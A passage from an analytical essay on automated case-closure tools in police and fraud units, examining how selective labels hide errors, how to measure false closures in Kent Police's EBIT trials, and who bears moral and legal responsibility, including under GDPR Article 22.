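In the false landlord example, suppose the fraud unit had seldom put much work into rental frauds and had got a result from 2% of them. The model learned to score them low, and the unit has since closed them all unread. A year later the developer retrains the model. If the closed reports count as having no result, the apparent success rate for rental fraud drops from 2% to zero. If the developer leaves them out, the new model has no recent rental frauds to learn from and has to extrapolate from other crimes. If banks have meanwhile become much faster at tracing accounts, so that an investigator could now solve one rental fraud in ten, neither version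 of the retrained model would reflect that improvement.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves how far this can go with a small example. Put in terms of reports, 90% are of a common type and 10% of a rare type, and staff would get a result from every one. The model has one adjustable number, which ranges from zero, where it treats the two types alike, to a maximum, where it strongly favours the rare type. If the model learned from the outcomes of all reports, it would settle at zero and send everything to staff. But if it starts anywhere above zero, it closes all the common reports. Staff then see only rare ones, all of which produce a result, and retraining pushes the number to its maximum.

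Judged only by the cases it sends to staff, this model looks perfect, because every one produces a result. Yet it wrongly closes nine-tenths of the solvable cases, and retraining on the same kind of records doesn't change it. The example is contrived because the model has no way to favour the common type, while most real models have more freedom to correct themselves. It proves that the damage can be as large as the model's settings allow, but not how often anything like it happens.

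Valdrighi and colleagues also offer a partial remedy. For each case without an outcome, the developer specifies a range that must contain the chance of a good result, and trains the model against the worst possibility in that range. There is then a calculable limit on how far the updated model can be from the one that full information would have produced, and this limit shrinks as the ranges narrow or more outcomes come in. In simulated lending, the method did nearly as well as retraining with every outcome known. However, the developer still has to choose the ranges, and without further evidence only a range of 0% to 100% is certain to be right.

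When software decides a case, the result of the option it did not take stays hidden. For a fraud unit or a police force, that option is an investigation, so missed cases stay hidden. When a bank blocks card payments that it suspects of fraud, missed frauds come to light because customers dispute them, but a genuine payment that the bank wrongly blocked leaves no outcome. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a system in which a language model studies past errors each week and proposes new blocking rules, which a separate program tests against known outcomes. Once a rule is in use, it blocks the payments that could have shown it to be wrong.

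### Two error rates

Once an organisation has examined some closed cases, it can calculate two quite different error rates:

false closure rate = false closures ÷ all closed cases

miss share = false closures ÷ all cases that would have produced a result, closed or not

Suppose that 1% of the fraud unit's 7,000 monthly closures, or 70 reports, are false. Investigators get results from 300 other reports, so 370 could have produced a result, and the unit has lost 19% of them. The head could truthfully tell the oversight body that 99% of closures were correct, even though, as a victims' group could point out, the unit throws away almost one solvable report in five.

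The false closure rate is more useful to the man with the standard letter, who wants to know how likely it is that the unit was wrong to close a report like his. The miss share shows a forum how much of the achievable work the organisation is giving up. Where solvable cases are rare, even a useless model will have a low false closure rate, because almost all the cases it closes will have been unsolvable. A forum that sees only this rate can't distinguish a good model from one that closes cases at random.

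### What EBIT's 3% means

The Kent Police test of EBIT avoided the worst of the selective labels problem. McFadzien, Pughsley and colleagues (2020), in *The Evidence-Based Investigative Tool (EBIT)*, applied the model to 931 cases from 2016, before the tool existed, so its recommendations could not have affected which cases police worked on. Police had solved 139 of them. EBIT would have sent 289 cases for investigation, including 113 of the solved ones, and left the other 642 uninvestigated, including 26 that police had solved.

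The published summary puts false negatives, the solved cases that the model would have missed, at 3%. This is 26 of all 931 cases, or 2.8%. Those 26 cases are 4% of the 642 that EBIT would not have sent on (the false closure rate) and 19% of the 139 solved cases (the miss share).

The first of these figures is arithmetically correct, but its denominator includes the 289 cases sent for investigation, which could not have been false closures. It is also hard to compare with the tool's earlier result. On the cases used to build the model, McFadzien and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 13%, which matches the 63 missed cases as a share of either the solved cases or the closed ones, but not of all 1,004. The miss share rose from 13% on those cases to 19% on new ones, as one would expect when a model is used on cases it was not built on, but a reader who saw 13% and then 3% might conclude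 that EBIT did much better on the new cases.

The summary also states that the model correctly forecast 97% of the cases that would not be solved, but the results show 78%. Police failed to solve 792 of the test cases, and EBIT forecast 616 of those failures. The 97% appears to come from subtracting the 2.8% from 100%. The same summary states that EBIT would still have sent 22% of the unsolved cases for investigation, which matches the 78% and is inconsistent with 97%.

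EBIT is still much better than closing cases at random. Closing 642 of the 931 cases by lottery would have lost about 96 solved cases, compared with 26 for EBIT. An oversight body could reasonably accept losing one solvable case in five if investigators could then spend the time on more serious crime, but it would have to know about the loss.

Even the 19% depends on how hard the police tried in 2016, because the test counts a case as solvable only if police solved it. Old records can show whether a model agrees with past practice, but not what better practice would have found. For example, if detectives had given up early on a case that a few phone calls would have solved, the test would count EBIT's closure of it as correct.

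### What live use could and could not reveal

In EBIT's first six months, investigators solved 175 of the 3,427 cases that it sent them, or 5%. In the test, police had solved 39% of the cases that EBIT would have sent. McFadzien and colleagues report both results but do not explain the gap. Part of the reason may be that experienced detectives had extracted much of the data for the test, whereas control-room staff answered the questions in live use. Police may also have been solving fewer of these offences by then. Live conditions differed so much from the test that it was not safe to assume the same error rates.

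Live use did not supply new ones either. McFadzien and colleagues plotted the share of cases solved at each score and found that it rose with the score. This is good evidence about the cases sent to investigators, because all of them were investigated. Police solved the top quarter of those cases 2.7 times as often as the bottom quarter. It is weak evidence about the other 4,520 cases, because police investigated very few of them. They also solved very few, and most of those were cases they had reopened.

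### The Kent randomised trial

Measuring false closures requires fully investigating cases that EBIT would have closed, and Kent Police did this about three years after the original tests. *Hold them or fold them* (McFadzien and Sherman, 2021) reports that the force sent 788 randomly chosen eligible cases for full investigation, including 428 that EBIT would have closed. Investigators solved 19 of the 360 cases that EBIT recommended investigating and three of the 428 that it did not.

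That gives a false closure rate of 3 in 428, or 0.7%, and a miss share of 3 in 22, or 14%. Because both figures rest on only three cases, they are uncertain. The 95% interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the result, runs from about 0.1% to 2% for the false closure rate and from about 3% to 35% for the miss share. The trial therefore establishes fairly well that very few of the closed cases were solvable, but it provides little evidence about whether the tool was missing one solvable case in thirty or one in three.

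| | Test on 2016 cases | Live use, early 2018 | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All cases** | 931 | 7,947 | 788 |
| **Recommended for investigation** | 289 (31%) | 3,427 (43%) | 360 (46%) |
| **Solved among these** | 113 (39%) | 175 (5%) | 19 (5%) |
| **Not recommended** | 642 | 4,520 | 428 |
| **Solved among these** | 26 | A small number, mostly reopened | 3 |
| **False closure rate** | 4% | Unknown | 0.7% |
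| **Miss share** | 19% | Unknown | 14% |

McFadzien and Sherman describe the result as more accurate than the original tests, and the false closure rate did fall from 4% to 0.7%. But the trial also had fewer solvable cases to lose, since police solved only 3% of its cases, compared with 15% in the earlier test. The miss share barely changed, given how wide the interval is. In both studies, EBIT lost roughly a quarter as many solvable cases as random closure would have. In the trial, closing 428 of the 788 cases at random would have lost about 12 of the 22 solved cases, and EBIT lost three. Its performance therefore held steady rather than improved, which is respectable for a model several years old.

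The trial also shows why the published 3% is a weak measure. If EBIT had closed all 788 cases, it would have missed all 22 solvable ones, but those are only 2.8% of all cases, the same figure as in the original test.

In the tool's defence, investigators solved one in 143 of the cases it would have closed, compared with one in 19 of the cases it recommended. A force short of detectives has good reason to care about that difference when the offences are minor.

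The trial's published abstract leaves open whether the investigators knew what EBIT had recommended. This matters because an investigator who knows that the tool recommended closing a case may make fewer phone calls. Such cases would then fail more often because of the recommendation, and the figure of three would underestimate wrong closures. Methods for comparing decision systems usually assume that what happens in a case depends on the decision applied to it and not on how anyone reached that decision, which D'Amour calls the "single-blind" assumption. Hiding the recommendation would help only up to a point, since an experienced investigator can see without software that a case with no suspect and an unwilling victim looks unpromising.

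McFadzien had also helped to build EBIT, and Kent Police supported the work financially, so a replication by outsiders would be useful. The Cambridge Centre for Evidence-Based Policing's *Research and Consultancy* page lists similar tools that the centre has built for Dyfed-Powys, West Yorkshire, and Avon and Somerset police, each from the force's own data. Each force would need its own replication, because Kent's error rates cannot be assumed to apply to models with different weights, used on other crimes by other staff.

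### How many closures to review

The fraud unit could start by sending a random 2% of its closures, or 140 reports a month, to investigators for full examination. Shared among 20 people, that is seven each, or about one extra day's intake. If a proportion *p* of closures are false and staff examine *n* of them, then

chance of finding at least one false closure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With *p* at 1% and *n* at 140, the chance of finding at least one wrong closure is 76%. So in about one month in four the unit would find nothing wrong, despite losing 70 solvable reports a month. To raise that chance to 95%, staff would have to examine 299 closed reports.

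Measuring the rate of wrong closures takes many more reviews than detecting a problem. To estimate a rate of around 1% to within half a percentage point, the unit would need roughly 1,500 reviews, which would take eleven months at 140 a month. It could combine the results from those months only if the model, the threshold and the mix of reports stayed much the same.

The unit can find more false closures for the same effort by reviewing mainly the reports that scored just below the threshold, where it would expect most of the mistakes. It can still calculate an overall rate if it knows each report's chance of selection and weights the results by it. But it also needs to review some reports from the bottom of the scale, because a solvable report can score very low if the model ignores account numbers typed into the description box, as the fraud bureau's scoring matrix did.

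### When the review finds nothing

If reviewers find no errors in a sample of more than about 30 cases, the upper limit on the false closure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases reviewed. The table applies this to the fraud unit, again assuming that investigators get 300 results a month from the reports that reach them.

| Closures reviewed, none of them false | Highest plausible false closure rate | False closures a month at that rate | Miss share at that rate |
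|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | 2.1% | 148 | 33% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 70 | 19% |
| 1,680 (a year at 140 a month) | 0.18% | 12 | 4% |

After one clean month, the head can say that probably at least 97% of closures are correct, but cannot rule out that the unit is losing a third of the reports it could have solved. A clean year would be much more reassuring.

These ceilings hold only if reviewers recognise a false closure when they see one. Someone had to enquire about the account to learn that the man's landlord was traceable, because nobody could have told from his report alone. If quick reviews catch only half of the false closures, the unit needs 598 reviews instead of 299 for the same 95% chance of finding one. Dutch banks' checks on closed alerts, which are often quicker than a normal investigation, probably miss some false closures for the same reason.

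The sample also has to come from everything that staff did not see. The fraud bureau's system quarantined some 9,000 reports by mistake, and a random sample of any size would have missed all of them if it had been drawn only from reports closed on a low score.

An average can hide a bad result for a small group as well. If one closure in a hundred concerns pension fraud, a month's sample of 140 will contain one or two, and the model could be closing every solvable pension fraud without reviewers noticing. An organisation worried about a particular group of victims has to sample that group separately. By the same arithmetic, it needs about 300 clean reviews from that group to conclude that the group's false closure rate is below 1%.

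## Whether staff can be responsible for cases they never saw

Suppose a year of random review shows that the fraud unit loses about 70 solvable reports a month. The oversight body will want to know whose fault that is. If the unit's rules name the investigators as responsible for all 10,000 monthly reports, it may well start with them. An investigator who has to defend herself over the false landlord has an obvious argument:

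1. It is fair to blame people for an outcome only if they knew enough about it, or were at fault for not knowing, and could have affected it.
2. She did not know about the man's report, and that was not her fault.
3. She could not have affected what happened to it.
4. It is therefore unfair to blame her for its closure.

The standard for blame at the start of this argument requires both control and knowledge. A staff member therefore needs to show only that, through no fault of her own, she did not know, or that she could not have done anything, while her accuser has to rebut both claims.

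She is only partly ignorant of what happens to the reports she never sees. She knows how many more she would receive without the model, so she can work out that the software closes the rest, and she will know from experience that some of those were probably solvable. This gives her no reason to pick out the man's report, but it may give her a reason to ask whether anybody checks the closures. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for people who could easily have found out, as the retired officer did by ringing the fraud victims on his area's monthly list.

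Whether she could have done anything depends on what the unit lets her do. In the unit as described, she cannot open closed reports. If she could search them, and an account number from one of her own cases matched the man's report, she could reopen it. But being able to open any one report would not give her control over all of them. At 20 minutes each, reading 7,000 reports would take each of the 20 investigators about 117 hours a month, or three working weeks, on top of their own cases.

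An accuser could instead reject the standard for blame, and Himmelreich (2019) describes several ways to do so in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*. Believers in moral luck think people can be responsible for results of their actions that they could not control. Others think responsibility depends on whether an outcome reflects a person's judgements and attitudes. Neither view gives much reason to blame the investigator, because she took no action that could turn out badly and the closure reflects no judgement of hers.

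Her defence therefore clears her of blame only for this closure. It would not excuse her for ignoring signs that the model was dropping good cases, and the managers who chose the threshold cannot use it.

### Matthias and the responsibility gap

If the investigator has an excuse, the blame may not fall on the managers or the model developer either. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with some machines they have excuses too. Normally, the operator accepts responsibility for a machine by running it as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible if it behaves in some other way. The manual passes control from the manufacturer to the operator because it tells the operator what to expect.

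A machine that keeps learning while in use upsets this arrangement. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift in an office tower adjusts itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had changed its own settings after installation. Nobody had enough control to take responsibility, which Matthias calls a responsibility gap. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

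The fraud unit's model fits this account only in part. It doesn't learn until the developer retrains it. A simple model such as EBIT, with its eight weighted facts, is easier still to inspect. Matthias is much less worried about programs whose contents people can read and correct.

Another of his arguments fits the unit far better. He writes that human supervision of a machine may be impossible "either in principle or for economic reasons". He discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. If an expert were always available to check its diagnoses, nobody would need the program. Similarly, if 20 investigators could check all 10,000 reports, the unit would have little need for automation.

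However, people can supervise a program without checking every case. A pathologist who visited twice a year and re-examined a random sample of slides would protect few individual patients, but would learn how often the program was wrong. Matthias anticipates something like this in a footnote, where he writes that even if 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, that is no guarantee against errors, and so doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility.

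He is right that nobody would have learned about the man's report from a false closure rate, but managers would have learned that they were going to lose some reports like his. People often blame someone for taking a known risk, such as speeding past a school, even if that person didn't know who would be harmed. And when supervision is impossible for economic reasons, it is usually because of a budget that somebody set.

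### Managers and control over a risk

Himmelreich develops this reply in detail. In his example, a commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Under his demanding definition, a person controls an outcome if there is some order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the person gave it and would not occur otherwise.

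By this definition, the commander does not control whether the drone bombs these particular soldiers, because given the same order in slightly different circumstances, it might have bombed someone else or nobody. But the commander does control whether to send a drone that may bomb somebody. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome. He argues that control over it satisfies the control condition, and that the commander has to answer for taking the risk.

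The manager who sets the threshold is in a similar position. The software may close some solvable reports with the threshold in place, but closes none without it. The manager's control over the man's report is arguably closer than the commander's over the soldiers, because a fixed model gives the same report the same score every time. But if the man had mentioned one more detail, his report might have scored above the threshold. The threshold would not have led to closure in every similar situation, so strictly the manager controlled only the risk of closure.

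A person may have to answer for a risk without being to blame for it. Himmelreich compares the commander to the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team must justify the decision and may owe the families an apology, but is to blame only if the decision was negligent or reckless. That depends largely on the evidence available at the time and the duties of the post. A fraud unit manager could give a respectable answer for a threshold if they had asked how many solvable reports each option would lose and had good reason for their choice, but not if they had copied it from another force without asking.

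This reply to Matthias applies only to people who had a real choice about using the machine, so a manager acting on a ministry's instructions bears less responsibility, and the ministry bears more. Himmelreich also assumes that each level of a hierarchy controls its own separate domain, which doesn't fit well with a unit where the developer recommends a threshold and a manager approves it. Because he focuses on control, a manager could still plead ignorance if the developer concealed a defect.

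Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap gives a further reason to doubt that the fraud unit's software created one. He proposes that a gap exists when nobody is responsible for something a machine did, although a person who did the same thing would be. An investigator who closed the man's report by hand would certainly have been responsible, so that part of the definition fits. But the machine must also be a minimal agent, able to form beliefs and make decisions, so the case for a gap is weaker when the software is simpler. A formula that adds up a few weights hardly qualifies as an agent. It is closer to a standing instruction to throw away certain letters unopened, and most people would hold whoever gave that instruction responsible for the lost letters.

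Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects the idea more generally, arguing that moral responsibility is a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technologies. For example, nobody needs a new theory of responsibility to question the managers of the fraud unit. But the man also needs someone with a duty to reply to him, and a flexible process does not guarantee that.

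### Four gaps instead of one

Some of this disagreement arises because "responsibility" covers several things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes four gaps, which can occur together or separately. They point out that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before machines could learn, and that a system with little or no learning ability can produce them too. The table applies their distinctions to the false landlord case.

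| Gap | What goes wrong | In the fraud unit |
|---|---|---|
| **Culpability** | Everybody who contributed to a wrong has a legitimate excuse. | Possible, if the managers chose the threshold carefully and the developer concealed nothing. |
| **Moral accountability** | People cannot explain their own or each other's conduct. | The investigators cannot explain to the man, or to one another, why the software closed his report. |
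| **Public accountability** | Citizens cannot get an explanation from a public body. | The man has a standard letter, and the developer owes him no reply. |
| **Active responsibility** | People do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. | Before random review began, nobody thought of checking closed reports as part of the job. |

Matthias and many of his critics are concerned with culpability, which may be the fraud unit's smallest problem. Even if an inquiry found the managers careless and established how much blame each deserved, the unit's investigators still could not answer the man's questions, and his letter would still contain no explanation.

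A gap in culpability may even be acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss an argument by the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compare intelligent machines with bridges. Bridges occasionally collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and society accepts that no one is to blame if engineers made the risk as low as feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are tolerable, but object that the comparison assumes a settled standard of reasonable care, when the dispute about AI is largely over whether people can establish one. The objection is a good one here, because it is much harder to say what share of solvable reports a careful fraud unit may lose than what load a bridge should bear.

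Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, sorts writers on responsibility gaps into those who doubt that the gaps exist, those who accept them without much concern, and those who think they matter. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further than acceptance, arguing that some gaps are welcome and that one advantage of autonomous machines is that they allow people to embrace them. This argument has some force for the investigators, who no longer have to decide which seven victims in ten to turn away. But managers still make that choice whenever they set the threshold, and it seems unlikely that the software relieves them of responsibility for it.

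### Choices that caused the ignorance

People who did not know about a case may still be to blame for not knowing. Some philosophers trace responsibility for an outcome that a person could not control back to an earlier act that the person could control. They call the earlier act "benighting" if it left the person ignorant.

Suppose that in January the head of the unit decides to save money by never sampling the closed reports. In June the head tells the oversight body, truthfully, that the unit knows of no false closures. This is a poor excuse, because the January decision ensured that nobody would find any. Still, the head is to blame only if the danger was foreseeable in January and there was an alternative. To judge this, the oversight body needs a dated record of who made the decision, what evidence they had and which options they rejected. Without that record, the head can say that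 nobody could have known.

Investigators seldom make decisions of this kind. An investigator who pressed for a higher threshold to reduce her caseload, knowing that good cases would be missed, would bear some of the responsibility. Usually, though, the responsibility lies with people other than front-line staff. Loi and Spielkamp reach a similar conclusion about the recruiter who relies on unsuitable software. Management set her training, incentives and time limits, and with different ones she would have used the tool less and spent longer on the candidates. Loi and Spielkamp call this "imperfect delegation", because she has formally handed a task to a machine but lacks the understanding or freedom that would make her fully responsible for the result.

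### A duty to ask

Someone who did nothing to cause the ignorance may still have had a duty to end it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's idea of active responsibility, which concerns what people should do before anything goes wrong, helps to explain why people often fail to fulfil this duty. Some do not realise they have it, like the technology manager in one of their examples who sincerely believes that limiting the harm her products do is not her job. Others know their duty but lack the training to carry it out, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

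Managers have little excuse for not asking about false closures, because finding out takes little effort. With 1% of closures false and 140 full reviews a month, the chance of reviewers finding no false closures in a year would have been about one in 20 million. Even if hurried reviewers had recognised only half of the false closures they saw, the chance would have been about one in 4,500. A manager who has run the system for a year and says that no problem came to light has probably not looked for one.

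An investigator's duty to ask is much smaller. We can reasonably expect her to find out what happens to the reports that do not reach her and whether anyone checks them. If a manager assures her that someone does, she can normally rely on the answer. Expecting her to keep auditing the model, without access to the closed reports or time to read them, would give her a duty she cannot carry out. Lyu and colleagues' interviewees in British public services complained of this sort of mismatch between what staff are expected to do and what they can do.

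She might also avoid asking about the missing reports because the model has cut her caseload by more than two-thirds, and a question could bring some of those reports back. That would be understandable, but it is a reason for managers to tell staff about false closures without being asked.

### Warnings that nobody passed on

Investigators are most exposed to blame when they find evidence that the model is making mistakes. Suppose the investigator is working on another rental fraud and discovers that the software closed reports from five earlier victims who had all named the same bank account. She tells nobody, and a month later the software closes a sixth. Her original defence no longer works, because she knew about the pattern and could have reported it.

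She is to blame for her silence. Whether she is also to blame for the sixth victim's loss depends partly on what the managers would have done with her warning. If they had already ignored three similar warnings, hers might have made no difference, although she would still have to explain why she kept quiet. She is not to blame for the first five closures, which happened before she knew anything.

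Staff can notice problems with cases they do not normally see, as the national fraud bureau's crime reviewers did when they came to distrust the scoring matrix. Under a duty to report warnings, staff have to tell someone who can act on the problem, which is less demanding than the extra reading that one team of reviewers took on. The organisation has to give staff somewhere to send a warning, record its arrival, and let somebody reopen the affected reports. Once a manager receives a specific warning, most of the responsibility for acting on it passes to the manager.

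Staff find such evidence largely by luck, when a closed report is connected with an open one, so a manager should not be very reassured when staff raise no concerns.

### Answering for a post

Some responsibility comes with a post and does not require fault. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, proposes that people have to answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, however careful they were. He calls this strict moral answerability. His main example, from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them his account of what happened and an assurance that he took proper care.

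Kiener acknowledges that most philosophers do not count this as genuine moral responsibility, and he offers it as the best explanation of such cases, not as a proof. It does explain what most people would expect from the head of the fraud unit. The unit's threshold closed the man's report, and the head's duties include guarding against the loss of good cases. If the man asks why nobody looked at his report, the head can say that the threshold was reasonable as part of the answer, but should not be able to dismiss the question on that basis.

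The investigator does not meet Kiener's test, because she did not cause the closure. The unit's rules can give her a duty to guard against lost cases, but that duty would not make her a cause of this loss. It also doesn't matter whether, with 500 reports a month, she would have dropped the man's report herself. Kiener compares two kinds of contributor to an accident and finds that someone who would have caused it if another cause had not acted first does not have to answer for it. The head cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that an overworked investigator would have closed the report anyway, because the threshold is what closed it.

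However, the model learned from old files, so an investigator who gave up early on rental frauds years ago contributed a little to the man's low score. For Kiener, even a tiny contribution is enough to make someone answerable. He accepts that this produces an "abundance" of responsible people, including engineers, testers, regulators and users. It seems excessive to add every investigator whose files the developer used, when none of them could have expected their files to be used to train a model. Kiener's view is less harsh than it sounds, because the size of a contribution can affect how strong the duty to answer is and whom to approach first. The man would start with the head of the unit, and would probably have no reason to go on to the retired investigator. Even so, a long list of people who each owe him a small part of the explanation may help him little more than having nobody to ask.

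Armies avoid this problem by making one person responsible. Himmelreich quotes a US Army regulation under which commanders "are responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". People can also take on responsibility voluntarily. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) mentions a proposal that someone of high enough standing could accept responsibility for what autonomous weapons do, and notes that some makers of self-driving cars have promised to take responsibility for accidents. A head of unit could make a similar commitment for all 7,000 closures. An investigator named in the procedures has made no such commitment, and it would mean little if she did, because she lacks the standing.

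Whoever is accountable for the unit needs to be able to get information from others. Loi and Spielkamp warn that accountability is only formal if the public can question an agency but not the developer of its software. The head must be able to find out from the developer why the model gave the man's report a low score, and be free to tell him.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

People do not always assign blame according to these arguments. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that when people cannot find anyone who deserves blame, they may look for a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) describes the likely scapegoat as the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when an automated system fails despite having had little control over it. Elish calls this person a moral crumple zone because blaming them protects the system, whether or not anyone intended it, much as a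 car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Believing there was too much water, they switched off the pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, and does not claim they were faultless. But the designers had given them misleading information, and the plant's managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filter whose blockage started the accident.

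The operators were at least present, whereas the fraud unit's investigators took no action in the man's case. They may still be blamed for it, because people looking for someone to blame often start with a name, and the unit's paperwork supplies one. If the standard letter comes from "the investigation team", the man will be angry with the investigation team. An investigator could thus become a crumple zone for a decision they had no part in. The managers might then give investigators a training course and leave the threshold unchanged.

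Elish's evidence consists of a few well-known accidents and their press coverage. It shows convincingly how blame can fall on the wrong people, but not how often this happens.

A manufacturer's instructions can also shift blame to front-line staff, sometimes fairly. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, describes the case of Angela Lipps. Officers arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 after facial recognition software picked her out as a suspect in a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. The manufacturer said that its system required "independent corroboration by trained law enforcement professionals". This was convenient for the manufacturer, but it was also reasonable, because the police could see the match and an ordinary investigation would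 have shown that Lipps was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. If the fraud unit's developer put the same sentence in its manual, it would require investigators to corroborate closures that they never receive.

### Whom observers blame

Experiments show more systematically whom people blame, and Lima and colleagues summarise several in which AI systems caused harm. People blamed an AI system that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed a human judge. Another study found much the same for AI systems described as autonomous, and research on medicine and self-driving vehicles has produced similar results. Observers are evidently willing to blame a machine, even though it cannot suffer punishment or feel guilty.

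In the bail comparison, either the AI system or the judge made the decision. In the fraud unit, the software made the decision, and the people who might share the blame made other decisions or none. The finding that observers blame software as readily as they blame a judge doesn't show how they would treat an investigator who never received the case, or a manager who set the threshold months before. They might blame only the software, but they could just as easily blame the staff too, because blame does not have to add up to a fixed total.

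Lima and colleagues suspect that explanations could make matters worse. Software that appears to give reasons for its decisions may look more like someone who deserves blame, and draw attention away from the people who built it. They also worry that an explanation can give the false impression that the people affected by a decision had control over it. The experiments on blame do not directly test either prediction. The second could plausibly come true in the fraud unit. Suppose the man's letter had explained that his report scored low because the bank details box was empty. He had typed the account number into the description instead. The explanation would be accurate, but it could lead him and anyone else who read it to conclude that the closure was his own fault.

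Findings about people who saw a case carry over poorly to people who did not. When a radiologist misses a tumour on a scan that software also examined, a juror can ask what a careful radiologist would have noticed. If the software flagged the tumour, the juror can also ask why the radiologist disagreed. If the software missed it too, the juror may be more forgiving. None of this applies to the investigator, who had nothing to notice and no recommendation to accept or reject. The manager, who decided in advance to accept every recommendation to close, is slightly more like the radiologist, but a juror would have to judge that decision as a policy, not as a reading of the man's report.

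The direction of the difference is hard to guess. Jurors might excuse the investigator entirely because she did nothing, or they might be angrier that nobody had looked. Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same account of the false landlord and varying only the investigator's part in it. In one version she approves the closure, in another she sees the score without the reasons, and in a third she never receives the report. Each group would then rate separately how much they blame the investigator, the head of the unit and the developer. If participants blamed the investigator nearly as much in the third version as in the first, they would be blaming her for her job title.

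## Whose decision it is in law

A court has less freedom than participants in an experiment to choose whom to blame for a closed report. Before it can review what happened to the man who paid the false landlord, it normally has to identify a decision and the person or body that made it. Judges developed most of the rules for doing this when a person had always made the decision. Legislatures have responded in different ways. The European Union restricts decisions that software makes alone. Several Australian statutes treat such decisions as those of a named official, and US tax law exempts some of them from a check that a human decision would have to pass.

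### The European restriction

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna (2022), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the GDPR*, trace the idea behind this rule to a French statute of 1978. According to *When is a decision automated?*, one reason for the rule was the fear that full automation would let human decision-makers abdicate their responsibility.

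Article 22 is worded as a right, but nobody has to invoke it, because the EU's Court of Justice treated it as a prohibition in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the company involved. The three exceptions allow an organisation to let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The regulation's preamble mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as something a law might authorise, so its drafters evidently expected tax offices to use that exception.

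An organisation cannot avoid the prohibition by having someone click to confirm. European regulators' guidelines require that a person with the authority and competence to influence the decision consider all the relevant data. Barros Vale and Zanfir-Fortuna reviewed more than 70 rulings, regulators' decisions and guidance documents issued up to April 2022. They found that authorities examined reporting lines and staff training to judge whether human involvement was real, although in several disputes courts accepted rather limited involvement as enough. These tests can be applied when an investigator approves closures. If no investigator receives the report, there is no involvement to test, and the question becomes whether the investigators' work on other reports counts.

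### Human review for some people only

Binns and Veale (2021) identify five complications in applying Article 22 to processes with several stages in *Is That Your Final Decision?*. The first is that a process can have adequate human input overall while some people's cases receive none.

An inspector might find nothing wrong with the authority, training and time of the fraud unit's investigators, but the care they take over other people's reports does not help the man with the standard letter.

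The wording of Article 22 favours looking at one person at a time, because the right belongs to "the data subject", the individual whom the data concern. *When is a decision automated?* applies Article 22 this way to ETIAS, the EU's planned travel authorisation scheme. Under the scheme's rules, software grants an authorisation if its database checks find no match, and national officials handle the other applications. The paper treats the grants as automated decisions even though officials decide the rest.

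Governments can also argue that software that only sorts cases does not decide them. Between 2015 and 2020 the UK Home Office used a tool that graded visa applicants by risk, partly on their nationality, and the grade determined how closely officers examined each application. When campaigners challenged the tool, the Home Office made this argument, saying the tool only allocated applications. It stopped using the tool before a court heard the case. The argument had some merit because officers still decided the applications. The fraud unit could not make the same argument about its closures, because nobody makes a decision on a report after the software has closed it.

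Mireille Hildebrandt's 2022 review in the online journal Jotwell sets out the other complications, which also affect the unit. It is unclear which step in a chain is the decision. In the man's case it could be the calculation of his score, the comparison with the threshold, or the letter. Automated steps that nobody notices can have a major effect whatever a person does at the end, and looking only at the final decision ignores how earlier steps limited that person's choices.

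It is also unclear whether Article 22 requires an actual effect or only a possible one. If it protected only people whose closed reports could have been solved, nobody could identify them without investigating every closed report. A court would therefore have good reason to count possible effects, at least for closures. Binns and Veale doubt that courts or regulators will manage to derive clear, fair and consistent rules for many realistic processes.

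### SCHUFA and the search for someone with reasons

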